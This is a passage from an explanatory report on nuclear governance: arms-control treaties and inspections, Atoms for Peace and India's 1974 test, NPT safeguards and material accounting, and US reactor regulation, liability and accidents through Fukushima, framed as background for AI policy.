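The Chemical Weapons Convention took longer to negotiate and covered many more countries. Iraq's use of poison gas in the 1980s made the problem urgent, and the end of the Cold War allowed Washington and Moscow to give up stockpiles they no longer expected to need. Chemical companies helped design the inspections, which made it easier to protect trade secrets. The convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect factories and oversee the destruction of chemical weapons. Members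 declared about 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023.

Inspectors have been far better at confirming the destruction of declared weapons than at finding hidden ones. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept some back and used chemical weapons again. In response, the convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another country, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

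Inspectors gave governments evidence they could use in public and made cheating harder, though inspections do not guarantee honesty and a treaty without them can still work. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, governments had to rely on spies and defectors.

### After New START

New START depended on cooperation between two governments whose relations were collapsing. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. It suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would still respect the treaty's limits, but Wasil and colleagues note that each then found it harder to confirm the other's compliance.

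The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the two countries negotiated a new one, but President Trump declined. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, called instead for arms control that included China. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball considers this a wasted opportunity. His organisation campaigns for disarmament, but accepting the offer would have done the United States little harm during negotiations, unless it wanted to deploy more warheads at once. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

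On 19 November Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries with the largest nuclear arsenals. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply.

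China has long refused to join the United States and Russia in nuclear cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. It usually says they must make deep reductions before it will negotiate. Xi did not repeat that condition in Shenzhen, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. This may be a sign of flexibility, though Chinese and American officials had not held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control since November 2023. In early December 2026 the United States and Russia had no treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals and were not negotiating a replacement for the one that had expired.

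## Sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use, 1953 to today

While the United States was building up its arsenal, it promised to share the peaceful uses of nuclear technology with the rest of the world. It gave dozens of countries reactors, fuel or training, and India used some of that help to produce its first nuclear explosion. Most of the inspections and export controls that now govern nuclear trade were introduced after the sharing had begun.

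### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower promised the United Nations that nuclear technology would be shared for peaceful use. In the *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), he warned that the knowledge needed to make nuclear weapons would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for medicine, farming and, above all, electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world". Eisenhower pointed out that the plan could start small, without the worldwide inspection system over which the Baruch Plan had failed.

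Eisenhower also had less generous motives. In *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, Krige calls the plan a propaganda exercise, meant partly to distract from the largest weapons build-up in American history. Eisenhower's aides suggested donating an amount of nuclear material that the United States could easily spare but the Soviet Union would struggle to match. Peter Lavoy adds in *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* (Arms Control Association, 2003) that officials feared the Soviets would offer nuclear help to developing countries first. But many officials also sincerely believed they had a duty to spread the benefits of such an important discovery.

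Congress loosened the secrecy rules in 1954, so American companies could export nuclear technology to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. By February 1956 officials had reviewed 25,000 technical reports and fully declassified about a third. The United States first offered research reactors for export at a conference in Geneva in August 1955, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016). These small reactors produce neutrons for experiments and making medical isotopes, but no electricity.

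By 1962 the United States had made grants for 26 research reactors abroad, according to a history by its Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Several thousand foreigners trained at American government facilities. *Difficulties In Determining If Nuclear Training Of Foreigners Contributes To Weapons Proliferation* (1979), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported that a few hundred of them had learned about enrichment or reprocessing, the two ways of obtaining material for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fissions easily, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

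The promised electricity was much slower to arrive. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission resisted exporting a small power reactor because he feared poorly trained operators might cause a disaster. Western Europe, which was not short of power, was the first region to benefit, and even there nuclear plants could not compete with coal. South Africa still has the only nuclear power station in Africa. The nuclear powers never gave up enough material to create the bank Eisenhower had described. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, became mainly an inspector and a source of technical help, and it opened a modest reserve of reactor fuel only in 2019.

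The fuel for research reactors also created a proliferation risk. The first exported reactors used low-enriched uranium, which is less than 20 per cent uranium-235 and unsuitable for a bomb. Designers who wanted more powerful reactors then turned to highly enriched fuel (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection*, 2017). In *Foreign Research Reactor Irradiated Nuclear Fuel Inventories* (1994), Matos counted 104 research reactors in 41 countries with used fuel containing American uranium.

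From 1978 the United States helped operators convert their reactors back to low-enriched fuel. The same centre's *The Final Stretch* (2020) reports that more than 100 reactors had converted or shut down, and that 33 countries and Taiwan no longer had any highly enriched uranium. Governments could correct this mistake because the fuel was a physical object and its suppliers knew where they had sent it, but after more than forty years they had still not finished.

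### India's 1974 test

In 1955 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called Cirus, and the United States agreed to supply its heavy water. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Some of the neutrons turn the uranium's more common isotope into plutonium. Cirus started up in 1960, and India built its own plant nearby to separate the plutonium from the used fuel.

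India had promised to use the Cirus reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, but had not agreed to inspections at Cirus. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. According to the Nuclear Museum, most of the plutonium came from Cirus. The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise. The claim was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States had spent years studying how to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. But the same device could destroy a city, and in 1998 India openly tested weapons.

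American officials had known of the risk in general terms. In 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, told the State Department that without effective international controls even India "would go into the weapons business" once it had plutonium. Yet Lavoy finds that officials never suspected Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, of wanting a bomb, even though he called safeguards "onerous" and asked for a power reactor without them, as well as for data on the effects of nuclear explosions. The United States refused both requests. But it was competing with the Soviet Union for India's friendship, and was so keen to make a deal that it offered the heavy water years before the reactor was ready.

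India might have built a bomb without American help. It had capable scientists and its own uranium, and it had negotiated an agreement with France on reactor technology in 1951, two years before Eisenhower's speech, according to *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*. The foreign reactor probably saved India years of work and a good deal of money. That is still a serious criticism of sharing the technology, though less serious than if the reactor had made the bomb possible.

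Canada suspended its nuclear aid to India within days of India's 1974 nuclear test. The main exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 they published common rules that required inspections of important exports and urged restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment. The U.S. Congress passed a stricter law the same year, requiring most buyers of American reactors and fuel to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, including those that used no American equipment.

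These rules controlled equipment better than knowledge. GAO found in 1979 that at least 23 foreign countries offered nuclear training and that published literature already contained fairly detailed descriptions of how to build a bomb. The suppliers' commitment also weakened. In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had been formed in response to India's nuclear test, exempted India from its main rule.

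### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Three articles contain most of the bargain, which the proposal "Chips for Peace" would adapt to AI.

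| Article | What it requires | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| III | Members without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material | Western governments accuse Iran of not complying |
| IV | Members may use nuclear energy peacefully, and those able to help others do so | Developing countries say they have received too little help |
| VI | Members negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm | Many members without weapons say the five have not done so |

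The complaint about Article IV is old. Developing countries had accepted the treaty partly in return for help with civil nuclear programmes. As the IAEA took on more inspections, they objected that this help received little attention or money, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history.

Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, and the nuclear powers can point to a fall in the world's stockpile from about 70,000 weapons in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But most of those cuts followed the end of the Cold War, China's arsenal is growing, and New START has expired. The Arms Control Association campaigns against this record in *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), and its complaint is hard to dispute. More than seventy countries, none of which has nuclear weapons, have joined a separate treaty, adopted in 2017, that bans them altogether. They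 ended their first review conference in early December 2026 with a joint declaration, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards work much like a financial audit. The operator of a nuclear plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check them against what they can count, weigh and sample. At an ordinary power station this is fairly easy, because the fuel comes in large sealed assemblies that inspectors can count. It is much harder at a plant that dissolves fuel or handles powder. There, inspectors calculate a material balance over a period, often a year:

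Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 50 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800 in used fuel, ships out 790 and has 57 left at the end. That leaves 3 kilograms unaccounted for (50 + 800 − 790 − 57).

The 3-kilogram gap need not mean theft, because some plutonium sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste, and every measurement has an error. If the typical error in the whole balance is 1 per cent of the 800 kilograms received, or 8 kilograms, a gap of 3 is unremarkable. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the typical error in this plant is as large as the amount inspectors most want to detect.

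Inspectors therefore have to choose how large a gap should trigger an alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of about 13 kilograms would produce a false alarm once in twenty years on average. But a theft of 8 kilograms would trigger the alarm only about one time in four. A thief would have to take about 26 kilograms, enough for three bombs, before the balance had a 95 per cent chance of revealing the theft. In a plant ten times as large, with the same percentage error, both the threshold and the theft needed for a 95 per cent chance of detection would be ten times larger.

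Real plants have the same difficulty. In 2003 Japanese officials reported a shortfall of 206 kilograms of plutonium at the Tokai reprocessing plant, accumulated over 25 years. They later attributed most of it to waste and radioactive decay, which left 59 kilograms unexplained. Nobody found evidence of theft, but the accounts alone could not rule it out.

Measuring more often helps catch a sudden theft, because less material passes through the plant between measurements, but it is less effective against someone who takes a little at a time. Inspectors therefore add seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras where material could leave the plant. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation,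 resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Even perfect accounts of declared material do not show whether a government is hiding other material. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had never entered. Iraqi engineers had been enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the Americans had used during the Second World War and later described in published reports.

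Iraq had also planned to take highly enriched uranium from its French and Soviet research reactor fuel, which was under safeguards, and use it in a bomb before inspectors could react, but the war interrupted this plan. The declared civil programme had given Iraq trained staff and a possible faster way to build its first weapon.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that countries can add to their existing safeguards. Countries that accept it must report much more, including their uranium mines, enrichment research and production of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that most countries use to enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces for dust. A few microscopic particles can reveal that someone enriched uranium in a building, even if the equipment is gone.

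More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but the NPT does not require them to. Even with the protocol, inspectors need some idea of where to look. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Dust samples later helped inspectors show that Iran's account of its programme was incomplete.

### Civil aid and weapons programmes

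*Spreading Temptation* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, tested whether civil nuclear help made weapons programmes more likely in general, beyond cases such as India and Iraq. He collected more than 2,000 agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. In the simplest year-by-year comparison, countries with at least one agreement were about six times as likely to begin a weapons programme as countries without one. The link remained when he allowed for other influences, such as wealth and military rivalry, and it was strongest for countries that faced serious threats. Fuhrmann argues that this is because civil aid makes a bomb cheaper and gives leaders more confidence that they can build one.

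Six times a very small number is still small. Fewer than twenty-five countries have ever started a weapons programme, so a few disputed cases or starting dates could change the result noticeably. Causation could also be reversed, since governments may seek civil reactors because they already want a bomb. Fuhrmann tried to account for this by estimating both effects together and still found that aid mattered, but this kind of model relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

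Other critics object that he counted agreements, even though promising to exchange scientists is very different from supplying a reprocessing plant. Matthew Kroenig argues that the danger comes mainly from help with enrichment, reprocessing or bomb design. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He suggested that these programmes make secret weapons work easier to detect and give a government more to lose from sanctions.

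Miller and Fuhrmann measured different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. A country could receive training and a research reactor, as many did, without building a power station. Together, the studies suggest that civil help raised the risk mainly where a government already had a reason to want a bomb and received technology for making bomb material. In 1979 American arms control officials expected about 40 countries to have enough material for at least a few bombs by 1985. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so having the means was plainly not enough. Lavoy credits the inspections and rules that grew out of Atoms for Peace with helping to stop military programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea.

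### Inspections and the treaty in 2026

The system is now under severe strain in Iran. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including facilities under IAEA safeguards. On 12 June Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the attacks began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that attackers hit nuclear facilities again in a new war that began on 28 February 2026.

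The IAEA last estimated Iran's most highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025 (EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026)). Iran had enriched it to up to 60 per cent, so it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb, so Iran could make about ten bombs if it enriched the stock further. The bombing damaged Iran's known enrichment plants but left inspectors unable to say where this uranium is.

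In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption was blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026), a report from Iran's state broadcaster. Iran's reluctance to show inspectors what survived the bombing is understandable, much as Stalin's fear of revealing targets was in 1946. But without inspections, no one can check whether Iran is keeping its promise not to build a weapon.

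The same dispute contributed to the failure of the NPT's review conference in New York in May 2026, the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The American delegation insisted on a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous". *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. The treaty's obligations remain in force without an agreed document, so the loss of inspections in Iran is a more immediate danger than the failed conference.

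Iran may also leave the treaty. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board in September 2026, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members were still debating the idea in November. Article X lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only while Iran is a party to the treaty, so withdrawal would end its legal duty under that agreement to admit inspectors.

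## Nuclear power plants: liability, regulators and reactor accidents, 1954 to today

American utilities ordered dozens of large nuclear power plants before anyone had run one of that size. The government wrote many of the safety rules while the plants were under construction and tightened them after accidents. Investigators know of no member of the public killed by radiation from an American commercial reactor, but utilities all but stopped ordering new plants after 1978. People still argue over whether the regulators were too lenient or too strict.

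### One agency with two jobs

The 1954 law that let private companies use nuclear technology required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage a nuclear industry and to protect the public from its hazards. In 1955, AEC commissioner Willard Libby said the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill the technology at birth. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the government's own account, concludes that the AEC took safety seriously but considered industrial growth more urgent.

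In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor, later called Fermi 1, within 30 miles of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to be confident that the reactor could run safely there. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor. It approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before starting the reactor.

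Two of Fermi 1's 103 fuel assemblies melted in an accident after the plant reached full power. No radiation escaped, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a study for a group that favours new energy technology. Detroit was not harmed, but the AEC had taken the risk without the evidence its own advisers wanted. Congress had already responded to that decision in 1957 by requiring the advisory committee to publish its reports and the AEC to hold a public hearing on every reactor. Senator Clinton Anderson attached these reforms to an insurance bill that the AEC badly wanted.

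### A seven-billion-dollar accident and a limit on liability

While Congress was considering that bill, the AEC published WASH-740, a study of the worst accident its researchers could imagine. The study assumed that a reactor lost its cooling water and that both the emergency cooling and the containment failed, the containment being the strong building around the reactor. It estimated up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, from Environment & Society Portal, also gives a figure of 43,000 injuries. A poll of experts put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor each year, but the AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of that chance (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

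Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. A General Electric executive warned Congress that his company would stop work on a plant it was building unless the government provided more cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the total, $560 million. Anderson had chosen the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry an unlimited guarantee. The cap equalled 8 per cent of the damage in WASH-740's worst case.

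Starting in 1975, Congress replaced most of the public money with contributions from reactor owners. The later figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| | 1957 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | $60 million of private insurance | $500 million of private insurance per site |
| Second layer | $500 million from the government | Up to $165.9 million from the owner of each of 95 reactors |
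| Limit | $560 million | About $16.3 billion |
| Damage above the limit | Congress decides | Congress decides |

Owners would pay the second layer in yearly instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor, so collecting all of it would take about seven years. In 2024 Congress extended the system to reactors licensed up to the end of 2065. WASH-740's $7 billion is roughly $80 billion in today's prices, so the limit now covers about a fifth of that amount.

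Critics argue that the liability cap weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Suppose a $10 million improvement would remove a one-in-5,000 chance of an accident that does $90 billion of damage. On average the improvement saves the public $18 million, so it is worth making. With a $16.3 billion cap, the improvement saves the whole industry about $3.3 million in liability. The owner of the reactor saves only about $33,000, because after an accident it would pay the same $165.9 million as every other owner.

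An owner also stands to lose its plant. The accident at Three Mile Island led to about $71 million in payments to the public, while cleaning up the reactor cost around $1 billion. But even a $10 billion loss on the plant would add only $2 million to the improvement's value to the owner in this example. Removing the cap wouldn't close the gap either, since a bankrupt company cannot pay $90 billion. Supporters of the act point out that it assures victims a source of money, and that owners must give up most of their legal defences after a serious release.

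The critics are right that liability alone gives an owner too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, so most of the responsibility for prevention falls to the regulator. But the shared second layer of insurance gives every owner a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

### Orders ahead of the evidence

Utilities bought 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967. Many of the new designs would produce 800 to 1,100 megawatts, though nobody had experience running reactors much larger than 200. Between 1965 and 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent.

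In 1966 the AEC's experts realised that if the fuel in a large reactor melted, it might break through the containment building, which they had treated as the last line of defence. The public's safety now depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at anything close to full scale.

Researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling in late 1970 and early 1971 on a model reactor with a core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the model, without reaching the core. The model differed so much from a real reactor that the result proved little, but the AEC tried to keep it from the public and even from its overseers in Congress while it wrote interim rules. When the news came out, the secrecy hurt the AEC as much as the test result did. Hearings on emergency cooling took 135 days and exposed disagreements among the AEC's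 own experts.

President Ford signed a law in October 1974 that split the AEC in two. One new agency took over nuclear research and promotion, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety. Both agencies opened on 19 January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*. Congressional staff had considered such a split after the Fermi 1 dispute but advised against it, mainly because there were too few qualified people to staff a separate regulator. By the time Congress acted, utilities had ordered most of the reactors that the NRC would oversee.

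### Calculating the odds

The AEC had meanwhile hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineering professor, to estimate how likely a serious accident was. Its leaders hoped his estimate would "bury WASH-740". A 1965 update of that study had raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths, and the AEC withheld the update until 1973, when a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue.

Rasmussen's team broke each possible accident into a chain of smaller failures and estimated the probability of each one. If two pumps each fail once in every 100 attempts, and for unrelated reasons, both will fail together once in 10,000. That estimate can be far too low if one event could disable both pumps. In March 1975, a technician using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation on some electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours and nearly disabled one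 reactor's safety equipment, including the backups.

The draft *Reactor Safety Study* estimated the chance of a serious accident at one in 17,000 per reactor each year, while officials had been assuming one in a million. At that rate, 100 reactors running for 30 years would have about a one in six chance of at least one such accident. The study also found that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single events that disable several systems, and comparatively little from the huge pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators.

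The study's summary was much more reassuring. In the final version, published in October 1975, the NRC used the summary to claim that other kinds of accident were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plant accidents to kill large numbers of people. Critics objected that this compared well-measured risks, such as air crashes, with very uncertain ones. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before a small leak and human error destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island.

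### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, as designed. Rising pressure had opened a relief valve, which then stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

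Emergency cooling started automatically. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in a connected tank, which was rising. They had been trained never to let that tank fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow to a trickle. The remaining water boiled, which soon exposed the top of the core, and about half the core melted. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve and stopped the leak.

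The containment held, and less than 20 curies of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped. Two decades of health studies found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. But officials gave conflicting accounts of the danger, including a false alarm about an explosive hydrogen bubble, and about 144,000 people left the area.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. The commission reported in October that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures. It did not put all the blame on the operators, because their training was poor, their written procedures were confusing, and more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September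 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to warn its customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

The Kemeny Commission also thought the NRC had concentrated on licensing at the expense of safety and that "the old AEC promotional philosophy" survived in some of its offices. Splitting the AEC had changed the agency's legal duties faster than its staff's habits. The commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Congress did not do so. The commission also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence.

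### The industry's own inspectors

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta in December 1979, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. Another serious accident at any one plant could have closed them all. The main study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from this predicament.

INPO recruited many of its first leaders from the US Navy's nuclear submarine programme. Roughly every two years it sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who watch operators and maintenance crews at work and can spot shortcuts that a paperwork check would miss. INPO also reviews training programmes and circulates fault reports, so that a warning like the one from Davis-Besse reaches every control room.

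After each visit, INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5, but it does not publish the grades. Rees describes how INPO's president revealed them at an annual meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to sit among people whose businesses that plant was endangering. The utilities' mutual insurer, which covers damage to their own plants, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

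INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, but the NRC, which Rees calls the gorilla in the closet, can do both. For years INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the board that the company's recovery plans were inadequate and called the plant an embarrassment to the industry. The company's top executives left in 1988, and the first reactor restarted the following year. INPO's advice had much more effect once the NRC had closed the plant and the company was losing money every day.

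American plants improved greatly after 1979. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Longstreth and colleagues report that the plants produced just over 60 per cent of their maximum output in the 1980s and more than 90 per cent by 2000.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. It covered every plant from the start, so there are no American plants outside it to compare. The NRC also became stricter in the same years. It put at least two resident inspectors at each site, demanded better training, and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. Later, many states opened their electricity markets to competition and larger companies bought up single plants. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that these changes raised plants' output by about 10 per cent. French, Japanese and German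 plants, which did not belong to INPO, ran more reliably than American ones in the 1980s.

INPO probably deserves most credit for training and for spreading warnings, because both had failed at Three Mile Island and INPO worked on them directly. Even so, in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that both INPO and the NRC had missed for years.

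George Low, who had managed the Apollo spacecraft programme after a fire killed three astronauts, made the general case for self-policing a few days after Kemeny reported. Safety "must come from within", he told engineers in the National Academy of Engineering's *Nuclear Power Reliability and Safety in Comparison to Other Major Technological Systems* (1980), and outside inspections could only supplement it. INPO's record supports his claim that safety must come from within better than his claim that outside inspections are only a supplement. INPO also had unusually favourable conditions, which matter to those who want AI companies to copy it. The utilities used similar equipment and mostly had local monopolies, so sharing a lesson did not help a competitor.

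### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test for which the operators had switched off safety systems. The reactor's design was at least as much to blame as the operators, whose blunders "defied belief", according to Walker and Wellock. The Soviet government at first blamed the operators. The nuclear reaction in this type of reactor sped up when the cooling water turned to steam, and the control rods had graphite tips that could briefly increase power as they went in. Pressing the emergency shutdown button therefore probably made the power surge worse. Soviet specialists had noticed the problem with the rods at another plant in 1983 but had not fixed it or properly warned the operators at Chernobyl.

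The Chernobyl reactor had no Western-style containment building, and the explosion and fire spread radioactive material across Europe. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months. In 2005 a group of UN agencies estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 people most exposed. Other estimates, for Europe as a whole, are several times higher.

Governments agreed within five months on two treaties, one requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries and one on emergency help. In 1989 the world's nuclear operators, including the Soviet ones, founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to do for every country what INPO did for the United States. WANO copied INPO's peer visits, but no international regulator could shut a plant that ignored WANO's advice. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety is similarly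 weak. Its members submit reports on their plants and question one another about them, but the treaty imposes no inspections or penalties.

### Fukushima

The limits of this system became clear in Japan, whose utilities belonged to WANO and whose government had joined the convention. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and its reactors shut down as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the backup generators. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a wave of less than 6 metres. Without power for cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted.

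TEPCO's own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible at Fukushima Daiichi. Managers asked for more research and did not build new defences. At Onagawa, a plant nearer the centre of the 2011 earthquake, the owner had built on higher ground, and all three reactors shut down safely.

An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was "manmade" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, the same conflict of interest that the United States had tried to end in 1974. The regulator had let TEPCO put off improvements and left preparations for severe accidents largely to the utilities' discretion. Japan set up a separate regulator in September 2012.

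Five large commercial reactors have suffered serious meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the historical rate is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. That is roughly four times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate, although the three Fukushima meltdowns shared a single cause and Chernobyl's design was very different from the American designs the study examined.

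Few people died from radiation at Fukushima, but the evacuation and its hardships led to more than 2,000 deaths. According to the Congressional Research Service, damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion, compared with a liability limit of $47.8 billion for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States.

### Did caution cost more lives than it saved?

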